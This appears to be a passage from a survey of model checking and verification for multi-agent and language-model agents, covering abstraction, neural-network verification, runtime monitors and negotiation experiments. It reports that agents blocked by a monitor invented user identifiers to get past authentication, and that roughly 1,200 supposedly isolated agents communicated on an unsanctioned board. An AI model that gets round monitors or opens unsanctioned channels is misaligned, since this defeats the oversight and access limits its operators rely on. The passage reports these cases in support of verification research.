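Aruta and colleagues added natural strategies to the model checker VITAMIN, limiting its search to short lists of rules. The running time depends mainly on the number of agents in the coalition and the permitted size of the strategies. It changed little even for models with millions of states. The tests covered strategies without recall up to size 10. For strategies with recall, the tool checked only five steps ahead.

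A "no" from this search rules out only strategies within the size limit. The plan that Aruta and colleagues give for buying coffee from a vending machine has size 13, so a search up to size 10 would miss it. A "no" also takes the longest, because the tool has to try every strategy up to the limit. Aruta and colleagues therefore recommend running an ordinary ATL check first, since a coalition with no strategy at all has no short one.

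### Leaving out details

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details that seem unimportant. An average bridge player, for example, may treat all cards from 2 to 9 as "low". An action may have different effects in the merged states, so a tool builds two abstract models. In the lower model, the coalition may rely only on what is possible in all the merged states, while its opponents may do anything possible in at least one of them. A "yes" in this model carries over to the original. The upper model reverses the roles, so a "no" carries over. If neither model gives a certain answer, the result is a third truth value, "unknown". One then refines the abstraction by splitting some merged states and tries again.

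Kurpiewski tried this on the deal with 70 million states by varying how many card ranks the model distinguishes. With one, two or three of the six ranks, the answer was unknown. With four, the abstract models had 6.9 million states and gave a certain "yes". Checking them took 20 seconds, compared with 745 for the full model. Building them took 32 minutes, which brought the total to 33 minutes, compared with 75 for the full model. Starting with one rank and refining the model step by step would have taken about two hours, longer than using the full model.

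Abstraction is more useful when the full model is too large to build. With a 52-card deck and all low cards merged, the method settled 80% of deals with four cards per player and 20% with five.

*Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim, Jamroga and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids building the large model by removing variables from the agents' descriptions. The removal took less than a second in every test. The abstract system allows all runs of the original and perhaps some others, so a property that holds on every abstract run also holds in the original, but a counterexample may be spurious. This applies to temporal properties of all runs. If the property concerns equilibria, merging states can change the answer, as in the game with the referee.

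### Estonian elections with a coercer

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model of Estonian elections. Voters register to vote by post, over the internet or at a polling station, and each option has its own time window. A coercer later asks for proof of what they did. One type of coercer wants voters to abstain and punishes anyone who does not prove they abstained. The other wants them to take part and punishes anyone who abstains or refuses to show proof.

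The coercer's behaviour is fixed, so the formulas are temporal and contain no coalition operators. For forced abstention, the formula is G(unpunished → abstained), and it has to hold on all runs. If it holds, a voter can escape punishment only by obeying, so the attack works. The formula for forced participation has "took part" in place of "abstained". The model checker Uppaal, which is designed for systems with clocks, gave these results:

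| The coercer demands that voters | One vote only | Voters may vote again |
|---|---|---|
| abstain | obeying is the only way to escape punishment | a voter can take part and escape punishment |
| take part | obeying is the only way to escape punishment | obeying is the only way to escape punishment |

Re-voting thus protects voters from forced abstention but not from forced participation. The counterexample behind the one favourable result is genuine, since Uppaal also found it in the full model, which took less than a second.

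Without re-voting, the full model with four voters and three candidates had 79 million states and took 369 seconds. With five voters, it exceeded the computer's 32 gigabytes of memory. Removing the tally of votes did not make the model smaller, presumably because the votes themselves determine the tally. Also removing the way each person votes, and the records of all voters except one, reduced the four-voter model to 400,000 states and the time to five seconds. The method could then handle seven voters, though with only one candidate. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to automate the choice of which variables to remove and recommend asking somebody who knows the system.

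### Ignoring the order of independent actions

Ten voters who each fill in a ballot in private can finish in 3,628,800 different orders, and the model needs 1,024 states to record who has finished. If the order does not affect the property being checked, one order is enough, with 11 states. Partial-order reduction applies this idea to asynchronous systems, in which agents act at different times, by exploring only enough orders to represent all the others.

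The version of STV in *STV+Reductions* does this automatically for agents with imperfect information and no recall. Its examples include several voting procedures and trains that share a stretch of track. The reduced and full models give the same answer for formulas that contain neither X nor nested coalition operators. X is excluded because the reduced model may contain fewer steps between two events. Limited observation also helps preserve the answer, since an agent that saw everything could base its strategy on the order in which others act, which the reduced model does not fully represent.

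The saving depends on how independent the agents are. There is no saving on the shared channel, because the agents act simultaneously and every pair of actions matters.

### One agent at a time

Assume-guarantee reasoning replaces the rest of the system with a simpler environment, called the assumption. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, apply it to coalitions whose members have separate goals:

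1. For each member i, choose an assumption that allows everything the real environment could do to i, and possibly more.
2. Check that the real environment fits the assumption. Often it is enough to examine the agents within a few steps of communication from i.
3. Check that i can achieve its own goal ψᵢ in the simpler environment.
4. If all these checks succeed, the coalition can achieve all the goals together in the real system.

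The conclusion is valid because each member's strategy succeeds against a wider range of behaviour than it will face. A failed check is inconclusive, because the agent may fail only against behaviour that never occurs, or it may need help from the other members. On the shared channel, for instance, the agents can keep both streams of messages flowing by taking turns, but neither can keep its own stream flowing alone, so the rule cannot prove that they succeed together.

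Mikulski and colleagues tested the rule on a voting model with a coercer. They checked whether voter 1 can ensure that she is never punished unless she has voted for candidate 1. She can do this by voting for candidate 1, so the experiment mainly measures speed. On the full model, computing the bounds took 30 seconds for four voters, and the test with five exceeded two hours. With an assumption in which the coercer reacts only to voter 1, four voters took half a second, six took 135 seconds, and seven exceeded the time limit. Each additional voter multiplied the number of states by about 23 in the full model and by 7 with the assumption, which still included the other voters.

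Kurpiewski goes further and builds a local model that contains only one voter's states, using Uppaal to determine which transitions between them are possible in the full system. Kurpiewski then checked whether voter 1 can vote for candidate 1 without giving the coercer proof. In the full model, the check took 44 minutes for five voters and more than two hours for six. In the local model, it took less than a hundredth of a second for every number of voters tested.

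Most of the work now goes into constructing the local model. This took 67 minutes for eight voters and exceeded the limit for nine. When voters could vote again, it took only about 19 seconds for up to nine voters and less than a minute for 50, although the full model is larger. Uppaal has to check whether the rest of the system can run forever without involving voter 1. It finds such a loop quickly when re-voting is allowed, but otherwise has to search the whole state space before it can rule one out.

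### One proof for any number of agents

A result for nine voters does not cover ten. Parameterised verification seeks a single proof that covers every number of identical agents.

A simple invariant is sometimes enough to verify a system of any size. Gao and colleagues describe three agents in a ring that pass a token around. Only the agent with the token may enter a critical region, such as the code that updates a shared file. It may stay in the region for any length of time, and it passes the token to its neighbour once it is outside. Exactly one agent has the token at the start, and each step either leaves the token where it is or moves it to the next agent. Two agents can therefore never be in the region together, however large the ring is.

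The same analysis applies to rational behaviour. Each agent's goal is to be without the token infinitely often. Each agent can achieve this on its own by always leaving the region, so all agents achieve their goals in every Nash equilibrium, as on the channel with an arbiter. The token therefore keeps moving, and every agent receives it infinitely often. This argument also holds for any number of agents.

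Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed in 1986 that no algorithm can find such proofs in general. Suppose each agent in a ring stores one cell of a Turing machine's tape, and the token carries the machine's internal state to wherever the head moves. A ring of n agents can simulate the machine as long as the machine uses at most n cells. A machine that halts uses finitely many cells, so a large enough ring will reach the halting state. The claim that no ring ever reaches this state is therefore true exactly when the machine runs forever.

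The construction works only if the token carries information. If it carries none, as in the example from Gao and colleagues, many temporal properties have a cutoff, which is a number c such that if the property holds in all rings with up to c agents, it also holds in all larger ones. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi proved this in 1995, and for several common kinds of property the cutoff is five or less.

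Kurpiewski's local models suggest something similar for voting. The voters interact only with the coercer, and the size of one voter's local model does not depend on how many others there are. A proof that the local model is the same for every number of voters would extend the result for a few voters to any number. The experiments instead construct the local model separately for each number of voters.

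### Which systems are within reach

The table lists the largest cases reported in these studies. The times include building the model where the studies give that figure separately.

| Tool or method | Published | Case | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMAS, imperfect information | 2025 | Selene, two voters | 16,777 | 4 minutes |
| MCMAS-SL[1G] | 2025 | scheduler, six processes | 257 | 17 hours |
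| ATL\*AS, infinite runs | 2025 | scheduler, six processes | 257 | 21 seconds |
| ATL\*AS, finite runs | 2025 | counter | over 3 million | under 1.5 hours |
| STV, two bounds | 2025 | joint machine learning, five agents | 94 million | 9 hours |
| STV, local model | 2025 | voting without re-voting, eight voters | one voter's states only | 67 minutes |
| Assume-guarantee reasoning | 2022 | voting, six voters | 386,000 | 135 seconds |
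| Uppaal with variables removed | 2025 | Estonian voting, seven voters | 64 million | 14 minutes |
| VITAMIN, strategies up to size 10 | 2024 | test models | millions | similar to smaller models |

The number of states does not reliably predict how hard a model is to verify. MCMAS-SL[1G] took 17 hours on a model with 257 states, and STV's bounds were inconclusive on drone models with 330 states but conclusive on a model with 94 million. Long temporal formulas are hard to check even on tiny models, and partial observation can also make checking hard when agents' views differ. The easiest large cases combine a simple goal, such as eventually winning or never reaching a bad state, with agents whose uncertainty does not prevent the bounds from agreeing.

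More memory would help only a little. If each voter multiplies the number of states by 23, a computer with a hundred times as much memory can handle only one more voter.

These methods can therefore handle protocols with a handful of participants and small design problems. In a model of a factory with three robots, for instance, Kurpiewski found that an attacker has to take over two robots to stop production, but only one if the robots need recharging. The methods can handle a real election, with thousands or millions of voters, only if the property concerns one voter at a time and the others affect that voter in a limited way, or if somebody can prove that the result for a few voters holds for any number.

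## From the model to real agents

A model checker analyzes a model of the agents, so its result holds for the deployed agents only if the model is accurate in every respect that affects the result.

The model must include every action the agents can take. In the shared-channel model, agents can only send or wait, but a real transmitter might also be able to raise its power and drown out the other. The model must also correctly represent what each agent observes and include every way agents can exchange information. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. Equilibrium checking also requires the model to specify the agents' goals.

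Each assumption can look reasonable for one component and still fail for the whole system. *Don't Trust Your Agents, Verify Them*, Ferrando and Malvone's tutorial on strategic verification, collects real cases. In 2008, a local internet routing policy accidentally spread to other networks and diverted YouTube's traffic worldwide, although each network followed its own rules correctly. In 2012, a faulty software update activated obsolete trading logic on one server, which sent out millions of unintended orders within minutes. A model in which every server runs the same version would not contain that behaviour.

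### What a wrong assumption costs

A model checker might establish that coalition A can force the LTL formula ψ, that A cannot force ψ, or that the LTL formula φ holds in every Nash equilibrium. The table shows which of these results still hold if the model is wrong in one respect.

| Error in the model | A can force ψ | A cannot force ψ | φ holds in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent outside A has an extra action | may fail | holds | may fail |
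| A member of A has an extra action | holds | may fail | may fail |
| Members of A see less than assumed | may fail | holds | may fail |
| Members of A have a secret channel | holds | may fail | may fail |
| Agents outside A have a secret channel | holds | holds | may fail |
| An agent has a different goal | holds | holds | may fail |

A guarantee that A can force an outcome still holds if the model is wrong about the opponents' goals or if they conspire. It can fail if an opponent has an action the model omits, because A's strategy was never checked against that action. For security claims, which say that an intruder cannot do something, the main risk is that the model underestimates the intruder's actions and information.

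Modellers can therefore err on the safe side by including every action they cannot rule out. They give these actions to A's opponents when showing that A can force ψ, and to the intruder when showing that an intruder cannot force ψ. If the result holds in the exaggerated model, it also holds in the real system.

An equilibrium guarantee proved on a model can fail if the real agents have more or fewer actions than the model gives them, because an extra action can create equilibria as well as destroy them. Giving agent 1 priority on the channel removes every equilibrium in which GF s1 fails. If agent 2 then gets a jammer that blocks even priority messages, there are new equilibria in which it fails, such as one in which agent 1 always sends and agent 2 always jams.

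Good rules can reduce what the designer needs to know about the agents' goals. On the channel with an arbiter, agent 1 succeeds in every equilibrium even if agent 2 only wants to do harm, as long as agent 2 cannot bypass the arbiter.

### Putting a neural network into the model

When a trained neural network controls an agent, engineers have the network's exact program but usually cannot predict the agent's behavior by reading it. If the network is small, a verification tool can include the network itself in the model. A typical network consists of layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum x of its inputs and outputs y = max(0, x).

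One method encodes every unit as constraints. If M is a number larger than x can ever be in either direction, the unit's behaviour is exactly

y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ,

where δ is a switch that must be 0 or 1. With δ = 1 the constraints give y = x, and with δ = 0 they give y = 0. A solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which combine linear constraints with such switches, then looks for inputs that lead to a violation. The method is exact but expensive. A network with 64 units needs up to 640 switches to cover ten steps, and in the worst case the solver has to try exponentially many settings.

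The other method computes only a lower and an upper bound for each unit and passes these from layer to layer and from one time step to the next. This is fast, but the bounds can be too wide. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. It computes

y₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z = max(0, y₁ − y₂ + previous z),

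starting with z = 0. Taken separately, y₁ can be as high as 1 and y₂ as low as 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 in every step. After three steps the method can no longer show that z is at most 2. In fact z is always 0, because y₁ can never exceed y₂. The bounds miss this because they ignore that both units depend on the same inputs.

Hosseini and his co-authors combine the methods in a tool that tries the bounds first and uses the exact encoding only if the bounds are inconclusive. Even then the bounds save work. In the example, they show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ needs no switch.

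### How far this reaches

The tool checks LTL formulas for one or more agents whose networks may have memory, in an environment that can behave in several ways. Checking formulas about a fixed number of steps is decidable. For infinite runs the problem is undecidable in general, but the tool can sometimes find an invariant, a set of states that includes every starting state and that no step leaves. If every state in the invariant is safe, the system always stays safe.

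As with game models, size alone does not predict how hard a network is to verify. In one test, a network balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. For a network with two layers of 16 units, the tool proved within 12 seconds that the pole always stays within a given angle. For a network with one layer of 16 units, it found violations in under three seconds. With one layer of 32 units, it reached the 10,000-second limit for two of the four angles tested.

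One test checked the angle of a simulated moon lander controlled by a neural network with two layers of 32 units. Checking the angle after one step took at most 0.1 seconds. Checking it after ten steps took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the best earlier method. In the multi-agent test, two or four agents had to spread out over several landmarks, and each agent's network had two layers of eight units. The formulas covered at most 18 steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

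These results also depend on a simplified environment, because the tool replaces the physics with piecewise-linear approximations. The agents' networks are fixed, so the tool analyzes only the behavior those networks produce. Testing whether the networks form an equilibrium would require searching through each agent's alternative strategies.

### Games with neural perception

Another line of work uses neural networks only for perception, while an algorithm computes the agents' strategies. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) introduced the model for two agents. Each agent has finitely many states of its own and uses a neural classifier to sort the continuous environment into finitely many categories.

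Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, compute equilibria for such games. In their main example, two aircraft approach each other, and each has a collision-avoidance system made of nine neural networks. The networks receive the difference in altitude, both climb rates and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated horizontally. Every second, the system issues one of nine advisories, which determines the accelerations its pilot may choose from. Each pilot's trust in the system, rated from 1 to 4, changes at random depending on whether the pilot's action agreed with the advisory.

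The algorithm starts from one exact state, runs the networks on it, and considers every joint action. It repeats this for each resulting state until the time horizon, so it does not have to encode the networks. The resulting tree is finite but large. If each pilot could choose among three accelerations, there would be about 43 million sequences of joint actions after eight seconds, even without the random changes in trust.

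Yan and colleagues look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest total payoff over the whole horizon. They show that working backwards and keeping the best equilibrium in every state, as PRISM-games does, can give an arbitrarily bad result. Solving for the whole tree at once avoids this but quickly becomes too slow, so they propose a method that improves an equilibrium one part of the tree at a time. In both case studies, the aircraft and an automated car park, equilibria could improve on strategies that treat the other agent as an opponent.

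The guarantee covers only the chosen starting state, so aircraft that begin a metre further apart need a new computation. The strategies may also use the complete state, including information missing from the networks' outputs. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* notes that no general algorithms exist for agents that know only their networks' outputs.

Yan and his co-authors also credit Akintunde and colleagues with using mixed-integer programs to check ATL formulas for neural agents over a limited number of steps. Strategic logics can therefore handle neural agents if the networks are small and the horizons are short. The moon lander's network has a few thousand weights, while even a small language model has billions.

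### Language models as black boxes

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, such as sending a message or calling a software tool. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents. The proofs in these studies generally concern the plan or the software around the model, because the model is far too large to encode.

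Many agents follow a workflow, a graph that shows which step may come after which. AgentProof, one of the tools in the survey, extracts this graph from the agent's code and checks it against temporal rules. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% violated a rule that requires human approval. The check took less than a second for graphs with up to 5,000 nodes. The method works only if developers define the graph in advance, but many deployed agents plan as they go.

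AgentVerify places the language model inside a finite-state machine and allows it to produce any output at any time. This is the worst-case standard that ATL applies to opponents, and it needs no assumptions about the model's goals or competence. For example, if the software unlocks a payment tool only after a person has approved the invoice, then "no payment without approval" holds whatever the model writes. There is no guarantee that the invoice is eventually paid, because the model might never call the tool.

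Such a proof still needs a complete list of actions. If one of the tools can run arbitrary code, the agent may be able to make a payment without the payment tool, and the finite-state machine would not show this.

Other work verifies how agents share data. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, considers an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight booking. Meanwhile the user changes the date to 21 June, and the agent books the wrong flight. Khan gives machine-checked proofs, covering 274 proof obligations, for programs that detect or prevent this and similar errors. In tests, one method of preventing the use of outdated data increased the text the models processed by about 8% on one workload, and another method multiplied it by 1.6 to 2.3.

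The proofs assume that a language model always gives the same output for the same input, but real models often do not. Khan acknowledges that this matters. A detector can detect that the date changed while the agent was writing, but it cannot determine whether the new date would have changed what the agent wrote.

### Checking at run time

A monitor can check each action just before it happens, even if nobody can predict the agent's plan. Dantas and colleagues consider this the most mature approach. AgentSpec, for example, prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and needed only milliseconds per rule. ProbGuard instead learns a probabilistic model from past runs and warns when a violation becomes likely. It reduced household agents' unsafe behaviour by 65%, and they still completed 80% of their tasks.

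A monitor that checks actions one at a time cannot assess the plan they belong to. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past authentication. In ATL terms, the monitor can enforce that certain actions never occur, but not that the task is completed safely. No one has replicated the exact figures, and they come from two small models, so they are weak evidence of how often stronger agents would behave this way.

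Monitors can also test the assumptions behind a proof, such as whether agents follow the strategies that an equilibrium result relies on. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops such tests for repeated games and stochastic games. In stochastic games, testing directly whether the agents are in equilibrium becomes intractable, so the method only tests whether they comply with a policy specified in advance. Someone must already have shown that this policy is an equilibrium.

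### Agents that negotiate

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested what message checks achieve when language-model agents have opposing interests. Two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. A unit of A is worth 2 points to agent 1 and 1 point to agent 2, and these values are reversed for B. Splitting both goods equally gives a total of 300 points. Giving each agent all of the good it prefers gives the maximum of 400.

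The agents either talked freely, exchanged offers in a fixed format, or used this format with a program that checked every message. The program rejected messages that broke the protocol, such as an offer after the deadline, and flagged offers that looked like mistakes. Each row of the table covers 30 negotiations. Efficiency is the total as a share of 400, counting only negotiations that ended in agreement.

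| Model | Condition | Agreement | Mean efficiency | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed format | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | fixed format, checked | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | free conversation | 93% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed format | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
| Llama 4 Scout | fixed format, checked | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

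The 90% in the first row is too low, because two of the three apparent failures were agreements that the evaluation software missed. Albayaydh and Zhao stress that checking made the results less variable for both models. The effect is clear for the smaller model, but for Llama 4 Scout it is small enough to be due to chance. Checking hardly changed average efficiency, which is unsurprising because an equal split breaks no rule of the protocol.

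In a second experiment, three agents took part in a sealed-bid second-price auction, where bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. The item always went to the agent that valued it most. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid 90 only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

The theorem about this auction still holds. It states which bid is best, but whether an agent makes that bid is an empirical question. The inaccurate bids did not change the outcome here. In Albayaydh and Zhao's example, the next bidder valued the item at 65, so any bid from 75 to 100 would win at the same price. But against a rival bidding 80, a bid of 75 would lose an item worth 90. An observer who checked only who won would have seen no difference between the models, so replacing one with the other could change how agents respond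 to incentives without anyone noticing.

In a third experiment, three agents had to agree on how to share five tasks, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute the low success rate partly to flaws in their setup. All these results come from small models released in 2024 and 2025, and they show what can go wrong rather than how well current agents negotiate.

### Why strategic logics are rare here

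Only two of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues verify multi-agent systems. Both merge the agents into a single automaton, and neither uses ATL or any notion of equilibrium.

One obstacle is that a language-model agent has no goal formula γᵢ, only instructions in ordinary language and habits from its training. Another is the number of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words or word fragments, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of length 20, and each is a separate action unless the modeller groups them.

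Dantas and colleagues also point out that agents cannot see each other's internal reasoning, which makes ATL model checking undecidable if they have perfect recall. Designers can keep the problem decidable by limiting the agents' memory or making all communication public. The size of the resulting models is the more practical difficulty. According to the survey, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions.

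A fixed message format makes the action space manageable. If offers in the two-goods negotiation consist of whole units, an agent has 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible offers per turn, plus the options to accept or leave. Once the values of the goods are specified, this is an ordinary finite game that the methods for equilibria can analyse. But if the agents can also attach free text, they can communicate in ways that the model leaves out.

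Proponents want to use AI to make modelling easier. Ferrando and Malvone plan to use it to help users of their tool VITAMIN write models and formulas, and to speed up verification. Dantas and his co-authors propose assume-guarantee contracts between agents and mention a June 2026 translator from ordinary language into strategic formulas. Translation needs care, because a well-formed formula can have the wrong meaning. On one benchmark of planning problems, 96% of GPT-4o's descriptions were syntactically valid but only 25% were correct. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better, but a model checker cannot detect this kind of error, whichever model makes it.

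### Do cheaper proofs help?

Language models can now write many proofs themselves. The survey cites a system that produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in one benchmark. A proof checker verifies each proof mechanically, so it does not matter that a language model wrote it.

The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If a model omits an action or misstates a goal, further proofs about it will rest on the same mistake. When proofs take little effort to produce, however, it is practical to repeat an analysis under many different assumptions and find out which ones the result needs.

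Engineers can also build a system so that some of the model's assumptions hold. They can prove that the arbiter's code blocks every message sent out of turn, and that a sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs, allows the agent only the actions in the model. They still have to trust the hardware and whatever else lies outside the proved code, but they no longer have to guess what the agent might try. They cannot enforce goals this way, so a designer who relies on equilibria still has to observe the agents to learn what they want.
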